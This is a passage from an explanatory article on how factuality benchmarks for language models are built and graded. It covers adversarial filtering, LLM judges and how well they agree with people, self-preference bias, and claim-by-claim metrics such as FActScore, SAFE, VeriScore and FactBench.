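Every question in the original set is in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. The paper warns that the results may not carry over to other languages and cultures. Translating the questions would only partly help, because a translated question about an Arkansas court case still tests knowledge of Arkansas. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) tested more than 40 models on a separate set of short factual questions in Chinese. Separate sets can cover the facts that matter to speakers of each language, but their scores are hard to compare. If a model gets 60% in Chinese and 40% in English, the Chinese questions may simply be easier.

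### Questions that call for a search

Items for a search benchmark should be impossible to answer from memory, but nobody can guarantee that for every model, because models differ in what they trained on and when their training data ends. Cheng and colleagues settled for obscure subjects and questions that take several steps. If a model has a 60% chance of remembering each of two unrelated facts, it has only a 36% chance of remembering both. The 1,884 items in FACTS Search are of four types:

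| Type | Items | How the builders made them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Tail | 328 | People wrote questions that no single search result answers | How many solo studio albums had the most followed person on Instagram in 2017 released by then? (Two) |
| Wiki Two-Hop | 932 | A program replaced the subject of a simple question with an indirect description | In which month of 2017 did a drug, identified only by its database number, gain a special status in Europe? (October) |
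| Wiki Multi-Doc | 268 | Gemini combined facts from several related Wikipedia articles | What do the birth years of three Olympic boxers add up to? (5821) |
| KG Hops | 356 | A program chained together links in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts | What was the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*? (*Grave of the Vampire*) |

Programs and models generated five-sixths of the items. This produced many difficult questions with little manual work, but some are unlike anything a user would ask, such as a question about the sum of three boxers' birth years. Two-Hop questions make up half of the set, so they influence the overall score more than any other type.

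Three people checked every item. They used Google to see whether the answer was correct, looked for other answers that would fit, and judged whether the answer was likely to change within five years. Cheng and colleagues kept an item only if all three approved it on all three points.

The second check is especially important for questions built in steps. To illustrate the Two-Hop method, Cheng and colleagues turn "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" into a question about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. Ono has been married three times, so the new question has more than one possible answer. Automatic substitution can easily create this kind of ambiguity, which a person who knows the subject will notice.

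The five-year rule keeps the reference answers valid, but it is a serious limitation for a search benchmark. One of the main reasons to search is to find out what has changed, such as today's exchange rate or the latest version of a law. FACTS Search can test whether a model finds and combines settled facts, but not whether the model notices that a page is out of date.

### How adversarial filtering changes a score

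As a last step, Cheng and colleagues removed every FACTS Search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without searching. The same model later scored 60.0% with a search tool. This score is not a measure of how much searching improved the model's accuracy, because the benchmark excludes the questions it could answer from memory.

This is adversarial filtering, and all four sets use some version of it. The versions differ greatly in strictness. SimpleQA's writers could keep a question if at least one of four model answers was wrong, while FACTS Parametric required five models to fail. The table shows how often a question would survive each rule if every model had the same chance of answering it correctly and their mistakes were unrelated:

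| Chance that each model is right | Survives if at least one of four is wrong | Survives only if all five are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 94% | 3% |
| 10% | 99.99% | 59% |

Real models often make the same mistakes, so more questions would pass the stricter rule than the table shows. But the difference is still large. SimpleQA's rule lets in many questions that models usually get right, and the FACTS rule removes nearly all of them.

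A score on a filtered set therefore describes performance on hard questions. Suppose that a builder collects 10,000 questions from users and keeps the 1,000 that a group of older models failed. A new model answers 400 of these correctly, along with 8,550 of the 9,000 that the builder discarded. Its benchmark score is 40%, yet it can answer 89.5% of what users asked. If *q* is the share of questions kept, the error rate on the whole collection is

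*E* = *q* · *E*(kept) + (1 − *q*) · *E*(discarded)

which here is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105, or 10.5%. A benchmark score gives only *E*(kept). Without the other two numbers, nobody can work out how often the model would be wrong in everyday use. Even with them, the result would apply only to users who ask the same mix of questions as those in the original collection.

Filtering out even a few questions can noticeably change a model's score. As a final step in building SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues cut the set from 1,073 questions to 1,000 by removing questions that several leading models had all answered correctly. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score from 58.4 to 55.6.

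The main argument for filtering is that questions every leading model gets right cost money to run without helping to separate the models. But filtering can be unfair to a model that is used as the filter and later takes the test. Wei and colleagues checked for this by running Claude models on SimpleQA, because the question writers had targeted OpenAI's models. Their check doesn't rule out some disadvantage for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% of the questions right and GPT-4o got 38.2%, which suggested that the questions were hard for everyone, but Claude declined to answer 35% of them. Of the questions each model attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o 38.0%. Filtering also tends to concentrate wrong reference answers, because a model that gives the true answer to a mislabelled question appears to fail it, so the question is kept.

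### Replacing questions that have become too easy

By 2026 newer models could answer many of the original AA-Omniscience questions, and on October 27 Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a revised version, v1.1. According to the company's description of its methods, the new set has 3,000 questions, half as many as before. The company removed saturated questions and the 600 that Artificial Analysis (2025) had made public at the launch. It also added questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or contained errors, which the automatic revision and human review of the first version had missed.

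Most models scored lower on v1.1. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the benchmark's results page, attributes the drop to the change of questions and not to any decline in the models. A simplified example shows how this works. Model A answers 3,600 of 6,000 questions correctly and model B answers 3,300. The builder then removes 1,500 questions that both models get right:

| | Before | After |
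|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3,600 of 6,000 (60.0%) | 2,100 of 4,500 (46.7%) |
| Model B | 3,300 of 6,000 (55.0%) | 1,800 of 4,500 (40.0%) |
| Gap | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |

Both scores fell by more than 13 points on the revised test, although the models' knowledge is unchanged. The gap between the scores widened, so the revised test distinguishes the two models better. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing old and new scores directly, so tracking progress across a revision requires running the same models on both versions.

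Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on v1.1, at 79%. The best result when the first version came out was 39%. The 40-point difference does not measure progress exactly, because the questions have changed. But the revision made the test harder for most models, so Claude Fable 5.2 would probably have scored even higher on the original set.

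## Grading with a model and checking the grader

A benchmark with reference answers needs a way to decide whether each response matches. The simplest method is exact matching, where a program checks whether the response and the reference answer are identical text. This rejects correct answers that are written differently, such as "June 24, 1896" when the reference answer is "24 June 1896". A program that accepts any response containing the reference answer does little better, because it would accept "certainly not Paris" when the reference answer is "Paris".

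Some researchers instead use similarity scores such as ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. A response passes if its score is above a chosen cut-off. But these scores don't reliably measure whether two answers agree. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1923" share four words out of five, while a correct paragraph about the bridge may share only one word with the reference answer "1932". Short-answer benchmarks such as SimpleQA therefore use a language model as the judge, which can recognise a paraphrase but also makes mistakes.

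### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

Wei and colleagues' SimpleQA grader uses the same three grades as the SimpleQA Verified grader. It marks a response incorrect if any part contradicts the reference answer, even if the response also contains the right answer. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect.

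There was no formal study of this grader, but Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 with each grade, and disagreed with only two of the grades. In their check of the finished questions, however, 15 of the 56 human answers that the grader rejected were right. That share is probably so high because the person answering was nearly always right, which left few wrong answers to reject. About 960 of the 1,000 answers were correct, so 15 wrong rejections are an error rate of only 1.6%, yet they make up about a quarter of all rejections. For a model that got 400 of 1,000 right, the same error rate would produce about six wrong rejections among some 600. A grader's mistakes therefore matter more as models approach a perfect score.

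### Responses that confused the grader

To find the grader's weak points, Haas and colleagues collected responses from several models and had the grader mark each one ten times, at a setting that makes its output more random. They then read the responses with the most mixed grades and found four recurring patterns:

| Pattern | Reference answer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with extra information | Sri Prakasa, governor of Assam in early 1949 | Names him and adds that he stayed in office until 1950 |
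| Nearly the right number | 200 stars classified per hour | Three per minute, or 180 per hour |
| Says the information cannot be found | Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo, a footballer | Reports finding no such player and suggests reasons |
| Soft refusal | 7 years in a department | Says the show gives no exact number, but it was a long time |

The grader's verdict varied between correct and incorrect for the first two patterns, and between attempted and not attempted for the other two.

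For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues changed both the reference answers and the grader's instructions. The old instructions required numbers to be right to the last significant figure of the reference answer. The new reference answers state which numbers to accept:

| Kind of number | Accepted answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50 and inherently exact quantities | The exact number | 89 |
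| Roughly 51 to 10,000 | Within about 1% | 84 |
| Above 10,000 | Within about 5% | 12 |
| Codes, identifiers and errors | No range | 16 |

One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The reference answer is 8,282 and the accepted range is 8,199 to 8,365, so the grade for a response of 8,333 changed from incorrect to correct. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions, a change of about 20 answers.

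Ranges make the grades more consistent, but they don't always suit the question. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, but an answer of 2.1 million would fall within its range. The instructions also leave a loophole, because adding the word "around" can turn an error into an abstention. In one of their examples, the reference answer is 120,000 and the range starts at 118,000. An answer of "100k" is graded as incorrect, but "around 100k" is graded as not attempted, even though the number is the same.

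The other changes are to the wording of the grader's instructions. A response that lists several candidates must settle on one or it counts as not attempted, so a model can't earn credit by listing guesses. The instructions also include more examples of ways to decline, and they limit grading to the part of the response that answers the question. A response that named the right governor of Assam but gave the wrong year for his departure would be graded correct. That is reasonable for testing whether a model can recall one fact, but the grade would not reflect an error that a user would still read.

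### Two meanings of the same label

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the judge does look at the rest of the response. They focused on tests of hallucination detectors, which are programs that try to predict which of a model's answers are false. These tests need a label for every answer, which researchers often get by comparing the answer with a short reference answer under one of two rules.

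Let *a* be the answer, *R* the reference answer or answers, and *c* any claim in *a*. Under the rule for faithfulness, the label is 1 (hallucinated) if the reference fails to support at least one claim:

*y*(faithfulness) = 1 if, for some *c* in *a*, *R* does not support *c*

Under the rule for factual correctness, a missing claim is not enough. The claim has to conflict with the reference or be false:

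*y*(correctness) = 1 if, for some *c* in *a*, *R* contradicts *c*, or *c* is specific, checkable and false

In all other cases the label is 0. One of the questions in the study was which city the River Yarra flows through, with the reference answer "Melbourne". Some simplified answers would get these labels:

| Answer | Faithfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| "Melbourne" | 0 | 0 |
| "Sydney" | 1 | 1 |
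| "Melbourne, the capital of Queensland" | 1 | 1 |
| "Melbourne, the capital of Victoria" | 1 | 0 |

The two rules give different grades only for the last answer, which is correct and adds a true detail missing from the reference. Chatbots add such details very often. SimpleQA Verified's grader applies neither rule. It would accept the Queensland answer as well, because its mistake is outside the direct answer and does not contradict "Melbourne".

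Faithfulness is the right target when a model summarises a document. Valjakka and colleagues object only to measuring it by accident in a benchmark meant to test whether answers are true. To see how much this matters, they took 300 questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered each question. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, using the web where the reference answer did not settle a claim. A second person independently labelled 300 of them and agreed on 271.

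Seven language models judged the same answers under different prompts. In the faithfulness prompt, a hallucination was any claim that the reference answer contradicts or does not support, and the judges were told not to use outside knowledge. In the correctness prompt, information missing from the reference counted as a hallucination only if it was false.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

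The share of answers on which a judge and a person agree can mislead, because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. These are the results for GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt on Mistral's 300 answers:

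| | Judge: hallucinated | Judge: not hallucinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: hallucinated | 153 | 0 | 153 |
| Person: not hallucinated | 144 | 3 | 147 |
| Total | 297 | 3 | 300 |

The person and the judge agreed on 153 + 3 = 156 answers, so *o* is 52%. The person used the label "hallucinated" 51% of the time and the judge 99% of the time. If they had labelled at random at those rates, both would have chosen "hallucinated" for 0.51 × 0.99 = 50.5% of answers and "not hallucinated" for 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.5%, so *e* is 51%. Kappa is (0.520 − 0.510) / (1 − 0.510), or 0.02. GPT-5.4 caught every hallucination, but it also flagged nearly all the other answers.

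When the same judge graded the same answers with the correctness prompt, it raised 40 false alarms and missed 17 hallucinations. Its agreement with the unchanged human labels rose to 81%, chance agreement was about 50%, and kappa was 0.62.

All seven judges graded Mistral's answers under both prompts:

| Judge | Faithfulness: false alarms / misses | Kappa | Correctness: false alarms / misses | Kappa |
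|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 144 / 0 | 0.02 | 40 / 17 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 117 / 2 | 0.19 | 32 / 24 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5-nano | 72 / 19 | 0.39 | 23 / 37 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 / 18 | 0.69 | 24 / 20 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60 / 33 | 0.38 | 15 / 61 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89 / 28 | 0.21 | 34 / 52 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65 / 43 | 0.28 | 2 / 117 | 0.22 |

Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar results under both prompts, but that does not make it the better judge. GPT-5.4 may have followed the faithfulness prompt more literally, and a researcher measuring faithfulness might prefer it. Settling that would require human labels for faithfulness, which the study did not collect.

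Llama-3-8B did worse with the correctness prompt and missed 117 of 153 hallucinations. Yet all seven judges had passed a preliminary test of six simple cases, including a right answer with a true extra detail, so passing a few such cases is poor evidence that a judge can grade real responses accurately.

The correctness prompt was also longer and laid out as a series of questions, so its layout might have caused the improvement. To check, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short version of it and a structured version of the faithfulness prompt, then ran all four with GPT-5-mini. These are the kappas over the 900 answers:

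| | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The definition made a large difference, and the layout made a small one. A third prompt with more detailed rules for correctness did not consistently improve results.

In another experiment, the researchers took 138 answers that both people had labelled as free of hallucination and cut them down to the part that answered the question, reducing the average length from 48 words to 16. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 73 of the full-length answers but only 32 of the short versions. Extra detail was a major cause of the false alarms, though not the only one.

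Older automatic methods did worse than the best judges. ROUGE-L reached kappas of 0.35 to 0.47, mostly because it missed hallucinations. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, reached at most 0.05 at its standard cut-off. Like the faithfulness prompt, it has trouble because a full sentence usually contains more information than a one-word reference can support.

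The kappa between the two people was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for GPT-5-mini with the structured correctness prompt. Much of the gap comes from the 258 of 900 answers that broke off at the length limit. On complete answers, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.79 to 0.81 with the correctness prompt, compared with 0.83 for the second person. These judges disagreed with the first person on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, which is one reason to grade long answers claim by claim.

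### How FACTS checked its graders

FACTS Multimodal, the image part of the suite, has about 1,500 questions. For each one, people listed the relevant facts and marked some as essential. The judge checks separately whether a response covers the essential facts and whether it avoids contradicting the listed facts, the image or common knowledge. A response counts as accurate only if it passes both checks. In one example, a response describing a mural of the letters A to I covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's signature was in white on the mural, when it was in black below it.

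When the two verdicts are counted separately, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on coverage more often than GPT-5 (67.7% vs. 59.9%) but less often on contradictions (58.8% vs. 64.7%). Their overall accuracy was close, at 46.9% and 44.1%.

Cheng and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts on coverage and contradictions with human ratings. For coverage, people marked whether a response supported each essential fact. For contradictions, they checked the response sentence by sentence. The published measure is macro F1. For each verdict, pass or fail, an F1 score combines precision (how often people agree when the judge gives that verdict) with recall (how often the judge gives that verdict when people do). Macro F1 averages the two scores, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one.

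| | Coverage | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 72.3 | 78.2 |
| People agree when the judge passes a response | 82.4% | 90.7% |
| People agree when the judge fails a response | 64.6% | 63.4% |

People therefore passed more than a third of the responses that the judge failed. The published precision and recall imply that people passed about 56% of the responses on coverage, while the judge passed only 44%. On contradictions, people passed about 72% and the judge about 65%. If the leaderboard responses resemble this sample, human graders would have given higher scores. The ranking could still be right if the judge is equally strict with every model.

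Cheng and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge for FACTS Parametric, the memory part. They added a fourth grade, "unknown", for cases where the judge cannot tell whether the response matches the reference answer. To check their choice of judge, they compared it with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, and the ranking of models stayed the same. This supports the ranking but does not show how often the grades are right, because the judges could make the same mistakes and Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the three on the panel. The researchers describe the grader's accuracy as high but give no figure for its agreement with people.

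Cheng and colleagues did publish such figures for the document part, where they tested several judges and prompts on 320 responses that people had rated. People approved about 79% of the responses, so a judge that approved everything would have a raw agreement of about 79%. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest raw agreement, 80.9%, but it was poor at finding unsupported responses, and its macro F1 was only 56.9. They instead chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which had lower raw agreement (75.9% and 71.6%) but the highest macro F1, about 65.

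### Whether judges favour their own family

Using judges from two companies was partly a precaution against a judge favouring responses from its own model family. Such a bias would distort a ranking even if the judge were accurate on average. The concern applies to FACTS, where Gemini models grade the memory and search parts and Gemini 3 Pro leads both.

The bias is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own family's responses simply because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own responses with separate "gold" judgments of the same responses. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) instead compares judges with one another. Four families of open models chose between pairs of responses, and no model judged its own. Counting ties as half, the Qwen judge chose Qwen's responses 62.0% of the time, while the other judges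 chose them 54.4% of the time. The bias is the difference, 7.6 points. The Yi judge had the same 7.6-point bias, although it chose Yi's responses only 49.7% of the time, because the other judges chose them 42.1% of the time.

All four families showed this bias, from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and it remained after Awuni and colleagues accounted for human preferences. Familiarity may be part of the cause. Text from their own family was easier for the judges to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated bias by 61%.

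Other researchers doubt that most measured self-preference is real. When a judge cannot tell which of two answers is better, some of its mistakes favour its own answer by chance, and these look like bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and attributed 89.6% of the measured effect, on average, to this kind of uncertainty. Half of the results lost statistical significance. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews the dispute and suggests that most reported self-preference may come from such measurement problems.

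The direction of the bias also varies between models. Of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own responses, nine marked them down and three showed little bias either way. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, two weaker Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B had the opposite bias.

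A list of criteria should leave less room for preference, but the evidence on this is mixed:

- In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges from two families graded answers against set criteria. The 5.6 Luna judges gave Luna's answers 0.874 and Sonnet 5's answers 0.886, while the Sonnet 5 judges gave them 0.861 and 0.864. Neither family showed a clear preference for its own answers, though one model per family is too few to rule it out elsewhere.
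- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias could noticeably change scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. It was smaller for criteria that were easier to verify.
- *CAREBench* (2026), on child safety, found that judges from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families were modestly more lenient towards their own family.
- *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every image-reading judge it tested. It was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and giving that judge a reference answer changed the size of the effect.

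Hiding the models' names does not stop judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias.

The bias is probably smaller for short factual answers than for these tasks, because comparing a date with a reference answer requires little judgement. On the memory part of FACTS, Gemini 3 Pro leads the best model from another company by 17.8 points, about twice the largest bias that Awuni and colleagues measured, so bias is unlikely to explain a lead of that size. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-5 by only 2.8 points on image questions, and a modest bias in the judge could explain that entire lead.

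### Validating a grader on a small sample

A few hundred human labels are enough to catch the larger problems. Valjakka and colleagues recommend stating whether the labels measure faithfulness or correctness, telling the judge that missing information is not a contradiction, and testing the judge against people who apply the same rule. In practice, a benchmark builder could proceed as follows:

1. Write the grading rules first. They should cover extra details, both true and false, as well as hedges, incomplete answers and approximate numbers.
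2. Pick questions at random and collect responses to each from all the models that the benchmark will compare. With 300 responses and 90% agreement, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. With 100 responses it is about 6.
3. Have two people label the responses without seeing the judge's grades, and have a third settle their disagreements. The kappa between the first two is a realistic target for the judge. If they find a wrong reference answer, they should record it separately, because it is a fault in the item and not in the judge.
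4. Use half of the questions to improve the judge's prompt and the other half to measure its agreement with people. Otherwise the prompt may fit the sample and fail on new responses.
5. Count wrong rejections and wrong acceptances separately for each model, and publish them with the prompt and the exact version of the judge.
6. Repeat the check when the judge changes or when new models write in a different style.

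The separate counts in step 5 are important because an overall figure can hide unequal treatment. Suppose that models A and B each answer half of the questions correctly. The judge accepts 95% of A's right answers but only 85% of B's, which are buried in long paragraphs, and it accepts 4% of each model's wrong answers. It agrees with people 93% of the time overall, yet A scores 49.5% and B scores 44.5%. If *q* is a model's reported score, *s* the share of its right answers that the judge accepts and *f* the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts, the corrected score is

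*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For B this is (0.445 − 0.04) / (0.85 − 0.04) = 0.5, the same as for A. With a small sample, *s* and *f* are uncertain, so the corrected score needs a wider margin of error than the reported one.

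## Checking long answers claim by claim

A single grade suits a one-line answer but not a biography, which can be right in some places and wrong in others. In ChatGPT's biographies, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted 4.4 pieces of information in the average sentence, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Researchers therefore usually grade long answers one claim at a time:

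1. A language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone.
2. It drops anything that nobody could check, such as opinions and greetings.
3. A program looks for evidence about each claim, either in a fixed source such as Wikipedia or through a search engine.
4. A judge reads the evidence and decides whether it supports the claim.
5. A formula combines the verdicts into a score.

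Suppose that a user asks about an imaginary lighthouse, and a model writes: "Carrow Head lighthouse is a lovely place to visit. Ann Mercer designed it, it opened in 1874 and it is 31 metres tall. The last keeper left in 1988, when the light became automatic." The first sentence is an opinion, so it drops out at step 2. That leaves five claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ann Mercer designed the lighthouse | A local history agrees | Supported |
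| The lighthouse opened in 1874 | A shipping register agrees | Supported |
| The lighthouse is 31 metres tall | The register says 27 metres | Contradicted |
| The last keeper left in 1988 | The search finds nothing | Inconclusive |
| The light became automatic in 1988 | A newspaper report agrees | Supported |

If *T* is the number of claims and *S* is the number that the evidence supports, the precision of the answer is

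*P* = *S* / *T*

which here is 3/5, or 60%.

### FActScore and SAFE

FActScore is the average precision of a model's answers, excluding requests the model declined. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and hired freelancers to check every claim against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

The human checks cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. This is weak evidence that it judged individual claims correctly, because wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. Tossing a coin for every claim would give a score of 50%, only 7.5 points from InstructGPT's true score.

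Relying on one Wikipedia page also causes mistakes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that says who directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The claim is true, but FActScore marks it as unsupported because the director's name is on the film's page, not Flaherty's.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from 2024, uses Google Search instead. It rewrites claims to stand alone, removes those that seem irrelevant to the question, and runs five searches for each of the rest. Zhao and colleagues had three people check 786 claims with access to the whole web, then compared the majority verdict with each method:

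| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| Wikipedia first, then one search if needed | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

The last method is their own. Other researchers have also tried to reduce the number of searches. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes one pipeline, FaStFact, that skips the search when a first check already gives a high-confidence result for a claim.

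### Raising precision by saying less

If the model had written only "The lighthouse opened in 1874", its precision would have been 100%. Min and colleagues warned that FActScore doesn't penalise a model for leaving things out, and they recommended publishing the number of claims per answer alongside the score.

The effect also appears with real models. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's precision was 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% in biographies of about 500 words. Asking for a shorter answer can therefore raise a model's precision without improving its knowledge. Precision probably falls because the model gives its most reliable facts first and then runs out of them. The drop does not seem to come from early mistakes leading to later ones. When the researchers put a false statement in the first sentence and let the model continue, the precision of the remaining sentences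 was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after a true first sentence.

The release of SAFE came with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, and with a score that takes length into account. Nobody can list every true fact about a lighthouse, so recall is measured against a chosen number of facts, *K*:

*R*(*K*) = min(*S* / *K*, 1)

F1@*K* = 2*P* · *R*(*K*) / (*P* + *R*(*K*))

If the evidence supports no claims, F1@*K* is zero. Here are the scores for the lighthouse answer and two shorter versions:

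| Answer | Precision | Recall, *K* = 4 | F1@2 | F1@4 | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five claims | 60% | 75% | 75% | 67% | 46% |
| Designer and opening year | 100% | 50% | 100% | 67% | 40% |
| Opening year only | 100% | 25% | 67% | 40% | 22% |

The ranking depends on *K*. The two-claim answer scores higher than the full answer if *K* is 2, the same if *K* is 4 and lower if *K* is 8. For answers with no more than *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (*T* + *K*). Adding a claim then raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current F1. With *K* = 4, the full answer's expected score would rise with any added claim that has more than a one-in-three chance of being supported. F1@*K* therefore discourages very short answers but can encourage guessing.

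LongFact's published results use *K* = 64 and *K* = 178. According to *HalluLens*, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was only 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. At *K* = 178, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 66.4. These large values suit the test because SAFE's procedure adds a request for as many details as possible to every prompt, as *FactAlign* (2024) notes, but they would be a poor choice for a chatbot whose users want two-sentence answers.

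Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They trained Llama 3.1 8B with five methods meant to make models more factual, and one of them, FAITH, cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. The resulting model was the least useful, with an F1@20 of about 0.04 compared with 0.37 for the original model, but it would have ranked first on biographies by precision alone, at 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the original.

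### VeriScore and FactBench

FActScore and SAFE extract claims from everything in an answer. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE's claims included "3.2 is a number" and four overlapping statements about one museum. Each of these counts separately towards the score. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only checkable claims about events or states, and uses the neighbouring sentences to work out what words such as "it" refer to. Three people compared its claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

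Splitting an answer into claims now seems fairly accurate. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims, in which one misstated the original answer and 13 made no sense on their own. But when Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

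VeriScore searches for each claim and gives the judge up to ten results. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using such results. The evidence supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. The other 42% were inconclusive, often because the claim was too vague or the results did not mention part of it. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported", so a precision of 55% doesn't mean that 45% of the claims are false. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure.

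Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, keep inconclusive claims separate. FactBench has 1,000 prompts on 150 topics, such as travel plans, medical questions and recipes, taken from real conversations with chatbots. Its pipeline, VERIFY, sorts the parts of an answer by type and keeps only facts and claims. It then searches in five rounds, using the results of each to improve the next query, and labels each claim as supported, unsupported or undecidable. The researchers chose prompts whose answers had the worst hallucination scores:

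*H* = (*U* + 0.5*D*) / √*V*

Here *V* is the number of checkable claims, *U* the number unsupported and *D* the number undecidable. Undecidable claims count half because, in a manual check of 570 of them, 57% were true. The full lighthouse answer would score (1 + 0.5) / √5 = 0.67. Because of the square root, a longer answer with the same share of faults scores worse. One four times as long would get 1.34. A model could therefore improve this score too by saying less.

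To compare models, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use precision instead, and they applied four methods to the same answers. These are the results, in percent, for the hardest prompts:

| Method | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 57.1 | 55.5 | 57.3 | 56.8 |
| SAFE | 67.4 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 64.8 |
| VERIFY | 75.7 | 73.8 | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 87.4 | 84.1 | 82.8 | 83.8 |

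A precision score is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it. GPT-4o's score varies by 30 points across methods, while the models differ by at most about 7 points under any one method. The methods disagree partly because Factcheck-GPT lets its judge rely on memory when a search finds nothing, while VERIFY labels such claims undecidable. The methods also split answers differently, and VERIFY used a different language model from the other three.

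Style can also affect the score. Llama 3.1 405B called a handbook for the Debian operating system "a solid foundation" for learning the basics, and VERIFY rated this claim undecidable. The smaller Llama called the same book a guide to the basics, which was rated supported. The larger model used adjectives like "solid" more often, which helps explain why it scored lower under VERIFY.

### FACTS Grounding

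When the answer must come from a given document, there is no need to search for evidence. *FACTS Grounding*, the document part of the FACTS suite, has 1,719 examples, 859 of them private, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Every prompt includes an instruction to use only the document. In one example, the document is about federal prosecutions over medical marijuana, and the user asks what one appeals court concluded. People wrote the requests, which cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. They avoided tasks that need creativity, mathematics or expert knowledge.

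*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced the benchmark. In the second version, Cheng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

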